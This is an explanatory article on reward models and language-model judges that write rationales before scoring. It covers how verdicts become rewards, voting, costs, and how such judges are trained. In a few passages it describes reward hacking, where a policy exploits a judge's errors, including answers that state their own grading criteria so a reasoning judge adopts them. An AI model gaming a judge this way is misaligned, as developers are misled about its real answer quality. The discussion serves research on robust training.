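# Reward Models and Language-Model Judges That Reason Before Scoring

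## Reward models, judges and the case for reasoning before scoring

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers so that developers can train the model to give better ones. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it good at continuing a document but less good at giving people the answers they want. Developers address this in a later stage, post-training, in which the model being trained, called the *policy*, answers prompts and receives a score for each answer. A few lines of ordinary software can score a sum or a piece of code. Nobody knows how to write such software for a condolence letter or a summary of a court ruling, so those scores have to come from people or from a model that stands in for them.

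People are too slow and too expensive for most of this scoring. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on one of its smaller open models, describes training steps of 128 prompts with 16 answers each, which means scoring 2,048 answers before each policy update. For several years, the usual tool was a network that read a prompt and an answer and output only a number. Many reward models now write a critique or a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict. The extra text takes time and computing power for every answer, so it has to improve the scoring enough to justify them.

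### How scores train a policy

In each round of training, the developer draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several answers to each. The answers differ because the policy picks each token (a word or a piece of one) with some randomness. The reward model gives each answer a numerical score. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more probable and those of low-scoring answers less so. The updated policy answers the next batch. Most set-ups also penalise the policy for drifting far from the model it started as. This process is called reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores derive from human preferences. The update reflects an answer's quality only through its score, so a bad answer is reinforced as much as a good answer with the same score.

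The older kind of reward model, the scalar reward model, outputs that number directly and writes no text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of the field, describe the usual construction: take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and fit a layer that produces a single number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

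$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that people prefer A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people actually made. If they chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the model barely changes. If they chose B, the loss is 1.70 and training pulls B's score up relative to A's. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability of 0.82, because only the gap matters. A scalar reward therefore means very little except in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

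The optimisation algorithm makes a similar comparison. Much of the recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO takes the group of $G$ answers that the policy wrote to one prompt and converts each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

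Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a judge's small, steady errors. Take four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1.73, and the best answer gets an advantage of 1.73. Now take four answers of equal quality, to which a judge that slightly favors bulleted lists gives 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.2. The bulleted answer also gets an advantage of 1.73, so the judge's slight preference pushes the policy as hard as one excellent answer among three poor ones. Some developers leave the division out. For training its model to carry out long tasks with tools, the Chinese company Zhipu AI gives a formula in *GLM-5* (2026) that only subtracts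 the group mean, so small differences stay small.

### What a judge is

A *judge* is any language model that reads one or more answers and writes a verdict on them. Some judges are ordinary chat models prompted to give a verdict. A *generative reward model* is a judge that is trained to supply rewards and generates its verdict as text. Usage in the literature is looser. Liu and colleagues, for instance, also count judges that are only prompted as generative reward models.

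A judge's *rationale* is the text it writes before its verdict, such as a critique, a list of criteria or a long chain of reasoning. A *reasoning judge* writes a rationale, and an *answer-only judge* gives its verdict without one.

An invented example shows the difference. The question is: "A shirt costs £40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" Answer A reads: "20% of £40 is £8, and £40 plus £8 is £48, so the shirt cost £48." Answer B reads: "£50." A reasoning judge might write:

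> The shop takes the discount off the original price, so £40 is 80% of that price, and the original price is £50. Answer A takes 20% of the wrong figure. Answer B is less helpful because it shows no working, but its figure is right, which matters most on this question. Verdict: B.

An answer-only judge would have to write "B" as its first and only word. It might well do so, but answer A looks more careful, and a judge that relies on appearance will prefer it.

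*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares answer-only and reasoning judges on creative writing. It measures both against a *gold judge*, a stronger model whose verdicts an experiment treats as correct. The gold judge agreed with human votes on 79% of story pairs, so its verdicts are not guaranteed to be right.

Judges also differ in what they read. A *pointwise* judge scores each answer separately. A *pairwise* judge chooses the better of two answers. A *reference-based* judge decides whether an answer agrees with a correct answer that the developer supplies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) drew these distinctions early on and described the drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so 16 answers to one prompt make 120 pairs. Pointwise scoring avoids this growth, but it can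 miss subtle differences between two answers, and its scores can shift when the developer switches to another judge model.

A language model is not the only thing that can score an answer, and an answer is not the only thing a language model can score. Applied to the shirt question, the main options look like this:

| Scorer | What it reads | What it might return |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise judge | The question and one answer | 2 out of 10 for A; 8 out of 10 for B |
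| Pairwise judge | The question and both answers | B |
| Reference-based judge | The question, one answer and the known answer, £50 | A wrong; B correct |
| Judge of single steps | The question and A's working, line by line | Taking 20% of £40: wrong step. Adding £8 to £40: correct sum |
| Rule-based checker | The final figure and the known answer | 0 for A; 1 for B |

A rule-based checker is ordinary software, such as a program that compares two numbers or runs tests on a piece of code. It takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. But it needs a known answer or a precise specification, and a crude checker will reject a correct answer written in words, such as "fifty pounds". A reference-based judge can handle unusual phrasing, but it can also misread an answer.

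Process reward models judge each step of a solution, so they show where it goes wrong as well as whether it does. A correct final answer can rest on a bad step, which only a step-level judge would detect. These models need labels for every step, and developers must first decide what counts as a step. Liu and colleagues find the benefit clearest when a developer uses the judge to pick among finished solutions or to steer a search. They find it much less clear in reinforcement learning, partly because step-level scores are noisier. Most of the debate about reasoning judges concerns scoring whole answers.

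### From prompted judges to trained ones

The practice took its present form in 2023 as a way of evaluating chatbots. Zheng and colleagues wanted to know which of two assistants people would prefer on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. They wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench) and built a website, Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in a month. They then prompted an off-the-shelf GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to judge the same kind of contest. It agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The paper also tried having the judge reason through a maths problem before grading the answers, and giving it a reference solution. Later work built on both ideas.

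In 2024 researchers began to train models to critique or reason before scoring. Liu and colleagues describe three designs. *Generative Verifiers* trained a model to check a mathematical answer step by step in writing and then label it correct or incorrect. Mahan and colleagues trained a judge to reason about two candidates, and took a majority vote over several of its verdicts. In CLoud, the model writes a critique, and a separate output layer then produces a scalar score, as in the older method.

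Judges trained with reinforcement learning followed in 2025. DeepSeek-GRM, a pointwise judge, learned to write its own evaluation principles and then critiques that apply them. *ConsistRM* (2026) credits it with inspiring much of the later work. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of pairwise judges that first classify a question as either a reasoning task or ordinary conversation. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes a weighted list of criteria and uses it to grade both answers. The judges learned partly by imitating the reasoning of stronger models and partly through reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for choosing the answer labelled as better and −1 otherwise.

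By 2026 laboratories were reporting that they used such judges to train their own models. DeepSeek went furthest, stating in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it no longer uses scalar reward models in post-training. It still uses rule-based checkers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy itself serves as a generative reward model and scores its own work using written criteria, so one network learns to answer and judge together. DeepSeek credits this arrangement with "highly robust scoring" and a much smaller need for human labels, though these are its own assessments of its own model. One worry is that a model that grades itself may fail to notice the kinds of errors it tends to make.

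Nvidia used a separate model as the judge for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), taking a large open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen series and training it further for that role. The judge reads the conversation and two candidate answers, works through the strengths and weaknesses of both, and then writes a helpfulness score for each and a ranking. For GLM-5, Zhipu AI combined rules, scalar-style reward models and generative reward models to produce the reward. Several large training pipelines now use reasoning judges, but dropping the older kind of reward model altogether, as DeepSeek did, is not yet general practice.

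### The case for reasoning judges

Proponents rarely set their argument out in full. Put together from what they write, with Chen and colleagues as the most explicit source, it comes to four premises:

1. Rationales make verdicts more accurate.
2. Rationales show why the judge reached its verdict.
3. A more accurate judge trains a better policy.
4. The judge stays accurate when someone optimises answers to please it.

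A rationale reliably produces a better policy only if the claims about accuracy, training and optimisation all hold. If any one of them fails, the rationale may still improve a benchmark score. The claim about explanation does not depend on the other three, since a readable verdict could help an auditor even if it did nothing for training.

One argument for reasoning before scoring is that **rationales make verdicts more accurate**. Chen and colleagues point out that a person comparing two answers has to work out which criteria apply, weigh them against one another, and think through what would happen if somebody acted on each answer. An answer-only judge has to do all of this in the computation behind a single token, whereas a reasoning judge can write down an intermediate result, such as the £50 above, and use it in everything it writes afterwards.

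Chen and colleagues illustrate their case with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One chatbot gave a tidy list of eleven symptoms, and the other gave a longer explanation with seven. A judge trained only by reinforcement learning praised the list for its range and organisation. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, wrote that "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss" were not typical of the disease, and chose the longer answer. Both judges wrote rationales, so the example supports only the claim that good reasoning beats superficial reasoning. Chen and colleagues describe the reasoning of earlier generative judges as often too shallow to help, and they concede that those judges generally did worse than scalar models. Their premise therefore applies to judges that have learned to reason well, not to every judge asked to write a paragraph before its verdict.

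The oldest of the four claims is that **rationales show why the judge reached its verdict**. Zheng and colleagues listed scale and explainability as the two main advantages of using a language model as a judge. Chen and colleagues call scalar models "opaque" and RM-R1's judgements transparent. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on training a very large reasoning model, sets a stronger aim, that a reward model should decide which answer is better and also "understand why".

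The case for reasoning before scoring rests on two claims. The modest one is that a rationale gives a reader something to check, which is true. In the sickle-cell verdict, for example, a doctor could dispute part of the judge's objection, because damage to the eyes is a known complication of the disease. A doctor given only a score of 3.7 would have no specific claim to dispute. The more ambitious claim is that the written reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. A judge could choose an answer because of its length or its place in the prompt and then write a plausible paragraph about accuracy. Reading the paragraph would not reveal this, so someone would have to change the answers or the rationale and see whether the verdict changed.

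A more accurate judge may not train a better policy, though researchers usually assume that it will. Chen and colleagues present reasoning as a way to provide accurate reward signals for training, but their headline results are scores on three judging benchmarks, which measure how often the judge picks the answer labelled as better. The assumption is reasonable, since a policy can hardly learn good answers from a judge that cannot recognise them. But the benchmarks count errors without distinguishing between kinds of error. Scattered errors tend to cancel out over thousands of answers, whereas errors that all favour the same sort of answer add up. Two judges with the same accuracy could therefore train quite different policies, and *R-Align* (2026) reports two judges with similar benchmark results whose policies differed greatly in quality.

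The last premise, that **the judge stays accurate when someone optimises answers to please it**, matters most in practice. Nobody wrote the answers in a benchmark to please the judge, but in training the policy changes at every step in whatever direction raises its reward, and it eventually produces answers unlike any on which developers tested the judge. *Reward hacking* means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of answering better. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano states, citing earlier papers, that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce this risk. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 also states that generative reward models resist exploitation better, but adds that their scores vary more, which is one reason for keeping the other kinds of reward in the mixture.

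The claim has a plausible mechanism, since a judge that works out the price of the shirt for itself is less likely to be misled by confident but mistaken working. But a reasoning judge also reads the answer closely and builds its rationale from it, which gives the policy more ways to influence the verdict. If an answer states its own grading criteria or claims to have met them, a rule-based checker is unaffected, but a judge may copy those criteria into its rationale and grade by them.

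## Turning a written verdict into a reward

A judge produces text, but GRPO and similar algorithms need a number for each answer. Developers can convert a verdict into a number in several ways, and the same judge can train a better or worse policy depending on which one they use.

### Parsing the verdict

The simplest method is a parser, a few lines of software that search the judge's text for its verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of training with rewards, gives "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" as an example of a pointwise verdict. The parser extracts the score $s$ and can rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

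$$r = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

On a scale of 1 to 5, a written 3 becomes (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Some judges check an answer against a list of criteria and write True or False for each. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, add up the weights $w_k$ of the criteria that the answer meets and divide by the sum of the positive weights:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

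Here $z_k$ is 1 for True and 0 for False. Suppose a medical answer earns 5 points for the right treatment, 3 for the right dose and 2 for saying when to see a doctor, and loses 4 for a dangerous claim. An answer with the right treatment, the right dose and a dangerous claim scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4.

A single total score gives every word of an answer equal credit, even a dangerous claim. Zhang, Lu and colleagues divide the total among the answer's tokens, using the judge's gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the verdict. On one set of research questions, this raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter policy from 65.9 to 68.9. Another language model did the grading, so the gain shows only that a model rated the answers higher.

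### Using the judge's probabilities

A parser extracts only the word the judge wrote. Before writing it, the judge computed a probability for every possible token, and those probabilities contain more information than the word alone.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, used them to score solutions to maths problems. Their judge reads the problem $x$ and the solution $y$, writes a rationale $v$, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The reward is the probability of "Yes":

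$$r = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v)$$

Suppose the network gives "Yes" a raw score of 2.0 and "No" a raw score of 0.6, with every other token negligible. The probability of "Yes" is then 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or 0.80. For another solution, the raw scores might be 1.0 and 0.6, making the probability 0.60. A parser would probably read "Yes" both times and reward the two solutions equally. A developer can get the same kind of reward from a pairwise judge by showing it the new answer as A and a comparison answer as B, then using the probability of "A" as the reward.

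When the verdict is a score, the equivalent is the expected score, which weights each possible score $s$ by its probability:

$$r = \sum_s s \, p(s)$$

If the judge puts probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on scores of 6, 7 and 8, the reward is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. If it puts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 on the same scores for another answer, the reward is 6.7. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, so using that score alone would give both answers the same reward. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason why a judge's scores can disagree with its own pairwise choices.

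*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, uses the expected score on a scale of 0 to 9 because it separates answers more finely. Expected scores also usually did better than single written scores in the tests in *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026). But the best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset, so a developer has to test the scale as well as the judge.

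Reasoning weakens both of these conversions. If a rationale ends with "so the solution is wrong", the verdict is almost certain to be "No", and its probability barely reflects how bad the solution is. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in a pointwise judge that reasoned before its verdict, and found that 42.3% of its probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that score distributions also sharpen after a rationale, which leaves the expected score close to the most likely score. This near-certainty applies only to a verdict that follows one particular rationale, because the same judge might write a different rationale for the same answer and give the opposite verdict just as high a probability.

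### Adding a numerical head

CLoud, the design that Ankner and colleagues described in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, avoids taking the reward from a word at all. Its separate output layer, or head, reads the model's internal state after the critique. That state is a long list of numbers, $h$, which the network computes from the prompt, the answer and the critique. The head multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds the results:

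$$r = w \cdot h$$

If the state had only three numbers, (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), then weights of (0.4, 0.3, 0.6) would give 0.2 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.1. This setup is in effect a scalar reward model that takes a critique as input along with the answer.

A scalar head that reads a judge's rationale can rank more accurately than the judge's own written score does. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on one small Qwen model, using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Scores that the model wrote after reasoning reached 0.588. An ordinary scalar reward model reached 0.673 without a rationale, and a head that read a rationale reached 0.706. Training the rationales to help the head raised this slightly, to 0.712. On this test, replacing the written score with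 a head improved ranking much more than adding a rationale to a scalar model did. The test questions came from the same sources as the training data, which may favour the head.

A reward head's accuracy also depends on the critique it is given. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer on 54.5% of reasoning questions without critiques. Critiques from a strong model raised this to 69.9%, while critiques from a weak one lowered it to 43.1%. Using a head also makes the reward less transparent, because the critique no longer states the number and a reader cannot work it out from the text.

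### Counting wins within a group

A pairwise judge does not give an answer a score of its own, but the policy usually writes several answers to each prompt, so the developer can have them compete. The reward is the share of the other answers that an answer beats:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,]$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and the bracket is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An answer that beats two of its three rivals gets 2/3. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about sound recordings, also allows ties and counts each as half a win, so a win, a tie and a loss give (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

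If every pair has a winner, the average win rate in a group is always one half. Four excellent answers therefore receive the same set of rewards as four poor ones that the judge ranks in the same way. GRPO would also discard the group's average if the judge scored each answer individually, but it would keep the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, which a simple ranking loses.

### Averaging and voting

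A judge that samples its words with some randomness will write a different rationale each time. A developer can use this by asking for $K$ rationales and averaging the rewards. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" over 32 rationales:

$$r = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

Averaging the probabilities from several rationales has been called majority voting, but the two methods give different rewards. Suppose three rationales lead to probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.03 for "Yes". A majority vote returns "Yes", or a reward of 1. The average is 0.65, which reflects the disagreement and restores some of the gradation that a single rationale removes.

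The case for voting is a matter of arithmetic. If each of five votes is right with probability 0.7, and the votes err independently, the majority is right whenever at least three are:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

If each of five votes is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right about 84% of the time. Voting helps less when the votes share errors. A judge that always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong and is right 87.5% of the time on the rest is also 70% accurate overall, but five votes raise its accuracy only to about 79%, and no number of votes can raise it above 80%. If all five votes are always the same, voting adds nothing. Voting can also lower accuracy. On questions where each vote is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

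Using different models as judges helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine judges went together and found an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts the number of judges $k$ and the average correlation $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

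All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Repeated rationales from one judge come from the same weights, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be more independent than those of separate judges. Voting across rationales removes the errors that vary between them, but not the ones the judge makes every time.

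### What the judgements cost

Scoring $G$ answers pointwise takes $G$ judgements. Comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$, or $G(G-1)$ if the judge compares each pair in both orders to offset its position bias.

| Answers per prompt | Pointwise | All pairs | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

Voting multiplies each of these counts by the number of votes. At the scale of Nemotron 3 Nano, judging every pair would raise the number of judgements per training step from 2,048 to 15,360.

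Writing rationales adds a lot of computation to each judgement. In the Meta and Yale study, the most thorough 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning before giving a pointwise score. Scoring eight responses to a prompt this way takes about 7,900 tokens. Comparing every pair of them would take 28 judgements, or about 27,500 tokens if the rationales were the same length. Even for pointwise judging, Liu and colleagues gave the reasoning judges 32 GPUs, as many as they used to train the policy. On the same hardware, training took roughly six times as long with pairwise judging, and they did not attempt larger pairwise runs.

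### Ties, coarse scales and failed parses

The way a reward fails matters as much as its average accuracy, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of answers. If a yes-or-no judge has an independent 90% chance of approving each of eight answers, it will approve all eight 43% of the time. The policy then learns nothing from that prompt, although the developer has paid for every judgement.

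Coarse scales distort the signal even when the scores don't all tie. Suppose a judge would give three answers 3.4, 3.6 and 4.4 if it could use decimals. If it can only use whole numbers, it gives them 3, 4 and 4. The small gap between the first two answers becomes a full point, and the larger gap between the last two disappears. Expected scores avoid most of this distortion, but they almost never tie, so GRPO can magnify trivial differences between equally good answers, as it did with the slight preference for bulleted lists.

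Sometimes the parser finds no verdict. In the Meta and Yale study, judges trained only to imitate a stronger model repeated themselves endlessly or otherwise broke the format in 5–10% of their outputs. Further training brought this below 1%. If failures are independent, a 5% failure rate means that about a third of all groups of eight outputs contain at least one failure.

When a judge's output is unreadable, the harm to training depends on how the software handles it. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 7, 7, 8 and 8, which give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. If the judge's output for the last answer is unreadable and the software records a 0, the advantages become +0.47, +0.47, +0.78 and −1.72. Training then pushes hard against one of the best answers and reinforces the two weaker ones. Asking the judge again or dropping the answer from the group would be safer, because a penalty in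 policy training punishes the answer for the judge's fault. A penalty makes sense when the judge itself is being trained, because the judge produced the bad output. Lee and colleagues do this by setting the advantage of an unreadable output one point below that of the worst readable one.

### Ranking-based reward construction

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that developers have been using generative reward models wrongly. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data and found the generative one much better at choosing between two answers. When they used the probability of its verdict as a reward, most of that advantage disappeared. Their alternative, ranking-based reward construction, bases rewards only on which answer won each comparison and discards the probabilities.

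One version bases each answer's reward on its wins against the rest of its group. Pairwise verdicts can contradict one another, which can leave answers tied. For example, if the judge votes eight times on each pair and prefers A to B by 7 to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3, each answer has one win and all three get the same reward. To break such ties, the method accepts the most lopsided results first and discards any later result that would complete a cycle. Here it keeps A over B and B over C but drops C over A, which leaves A with 2 wins, B with 1 and C with 0. Omitting this step lowered scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2 by 0.6 points with a smaller judge and 1.9 points with a larger one.

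The other version compares each answer with a fixed set of *anchors*, which are answers that an unchanging reference model writes in advance, and counts how many anchors the answer beats. The table gives the results for a Llama policy and an 8-billion-parameter judge. The AlpacaEval2 and Arena-Hard v2 figures are the policy's win rates (%) against a GPT-4 model's answers, and another language model decides which answer wins. MATH-500 is a set of maths problems.

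| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

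Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain. With a smaller judge, Wang and colleagues averaged the verdict probabilities over as many judgements as the ranking method used, and the policy reached 30.1 on AlpacaEval2, compared with 36.4 when the reward was based on wins within the group. The gain also isn't confined to benchmarks that resemble the training reward. The chat scores come from pairwise language-model judges much like those in training, but the policy also improved on maths problems with known answers.

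For a group of eight answers, using anchors reduces the number of judgements only if there are three or fewer anchors. Comparing the eight answers with one another takes 28 judgements, whereas comparing them with eight anchors, the main setting in the experiments, takes 64. The shorter training times in the table must therefore have some other cause, perhaps the way the team scheduled its hardware.

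Wang and colleagues also claim that win counts reflect how much better one answer is than another, which is doubtful for wins within a group. Once the method has put the answers in a strict order, each one has exactly one more win than the next, however large or small the gap in quality. Wins against anchors reflect the gap better, because two similar answers will often beat the same anchors and a much stronger one will beat several more. But the anchors stay fixed while the policy improves. Once every answer in a group beats every anchor, the rewards are all equal and the policy stops learning from that prompt.

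## How models are trained to reason before they score

An ordinary language model is often a poor judge, and no method of converting verdicts into rewards can correct wrong verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tested an off-the-shelf Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on pairs of short stories. The model reasoned before each verdict but agreed with the gold judge only 60.0% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The study's best training method raised agreement to 83.2%.

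A reasoning judge is harder to train than a scalar reward model because preference data record which of two answers people chose, but rarely why. A scalar reward model needs only the choice, but a reasoning judge also has to learn to give reasons, so its developer must either obtain rationales or find a way to train without them.

### Imitating written critiques

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects rationales and trains the judge to reproduce each one, followed by the correct verdict. The loss for a pair of answers $y_A$ and $y_B$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts, one for the rationale $v$ and one for the label $l$:

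$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(v \mid x, y_A, y_B) - \log p(l \mid x, y_A, y_B, v)$$

The first part adds up the loss on every token of the rationale. If the rationale has 300 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict is one of 301 predictions. A judge can therefore reduce its loss a good deal by learning to write like a critic, without its verdicts becoming more accurate.

A stronger model often supplies the rationales. JudgeLM, an early trained judge, learned from scores and explanations written by GPT-4. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues gave both answers and the label to a strong model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked it to justify the label. About 8,700 of these justifications were enough for the first stage of training. The drawback is that the strong model only had to justify a label it had been given, while the judge has to work out which answer is better without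 one.

Fine-tuning on human-written critiques does not reliably improve a judge's accuracy. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two small models on about 12,000 pairs with such critiques. Average accuracy over seven judging benchmarks rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for the Gemma model but fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for the Qwen model.

### Keeping the rationales that led to the right verdict

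A judge can also write its own training material if the developer has labels to check it against. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method called STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. The judge reads a labelled pair, writes a rationale and gives a verdict. Software discards the rationale if the verdict disagrees with the label. The judge then trains on the remaining rationales, and the cycle can repeat. Nobody has to write a critique, but pairs that the judge always gets wrong contribute nothing. STaR addresses this by revealing the label and asking for a rationale that leads to it, which brings back the problem of arguing for a known conclusion.

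Filtering alone did not improve accuracy. Mahan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 preference pairs, and took a majority vote over 32 rationales for each test pair. Accuracy was 67.75% before training and 67.4% after.

One likely reason is that a binary verdict is easy to get right by luck. Suppose a judge reasons soundly and chooses correctly on 40 of 100 pairs, and guesses on the other 60. It will be right on about 70 pairs. The filter keeps the rationales for all of these, but about 30 of them (43%) are poor rationales with a lucky verdict. This kind of filter works much better in mathematics, because faulty reasoning seldom produces the correct number.

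Filtering also throws away the failures, which could show the judge what to avoid. Mahan and colleagues put them to use with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of good and bad outputs. Here the good output $o_w$ is a rationale that ended in the right verdict, and the bad output $o_l$ is one that ended in the wrong verdict on the same pair of answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(o_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(o_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_l)}\right]\right)$$

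Here $\pi$ is the judge in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls when the judge becomes more likely to write the good output and less likely to write the bad one, relative to the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes. With the failures included, accuracy reached 73.9%.

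An example from the paper suggests how DPO training changed the judge. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge rated the longer list favorably for being more comprehensive. The trained judge cited the request for two species and chose the first answer.

### Rewarding the right verdict

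Reinforcement learning extends this idea, with the judge as the policy being trained. The judge reads a labelled pair and writes several rationales, each with a verdict. A simple program checks each verdict against the label, and GRPO trains the judge on the resulting rewards, without needing example rationales. The judge keeps writing new rationales as it improves, so it learns from its current mistakes.

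RM-R1 and three other projects published versions of this recipe in 2025: *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta; *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025); and *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from Georgia Tech and Amazon.

| Judge | Training data | Preparation before reinforcement learning | Reward for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 22,000 synthetic pairs | None | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
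| RM-R1 | Public sets of chat, code and maths pairs | Imitates about 8,700 justifications from stronger models | +1 if right, −1 if wrong |
| Reward Reasoning Model | About 420,000 pairs | None, but it starts from a model that already reasons at length | +1 if right, −1 if wrong |
| Think-RM | 6,000 examples | Imitates long rationales from a reasoning model | 1 or 0, or a graded version |

In standard GRPO, rewards of +1 and −1 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose a judge writes eight rationales for one pair and six reach the right verdict. With rewards of +1 and −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right verdict an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73 on both scales. If only two of the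 eight were right, each of those would get +1.73. Training therefore reinforces a right verdict most strongly on pairs that the judge usually gets wrong, and pairs on which all eight verdicts agree contribute nothing.

The supply of labels limits this method, and the projects got their labels from different sources. Whitehouse and colleagues made pairs in which one answer was worse by design. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model wrote an altered version of the user's request, then answered it. If the user asked for a trip to Rome with a toddler, the worse answer might plan a trip for a couple. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer reached the wrong result. This approach is inexpensive and needs no human labels, but the chat pairs mostly train a judge to detect that an answer fits the wrong request, with less practice at weighing two reasonable answers.

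*Reward Reasoning Model* used existing preference sets and added 180,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect response to a question with a checkable answer. GPT-4o provided another 80,000 labels, so that part of the training teaches the judge to agree with GPT-4o, even where GPT-4o is wrong.

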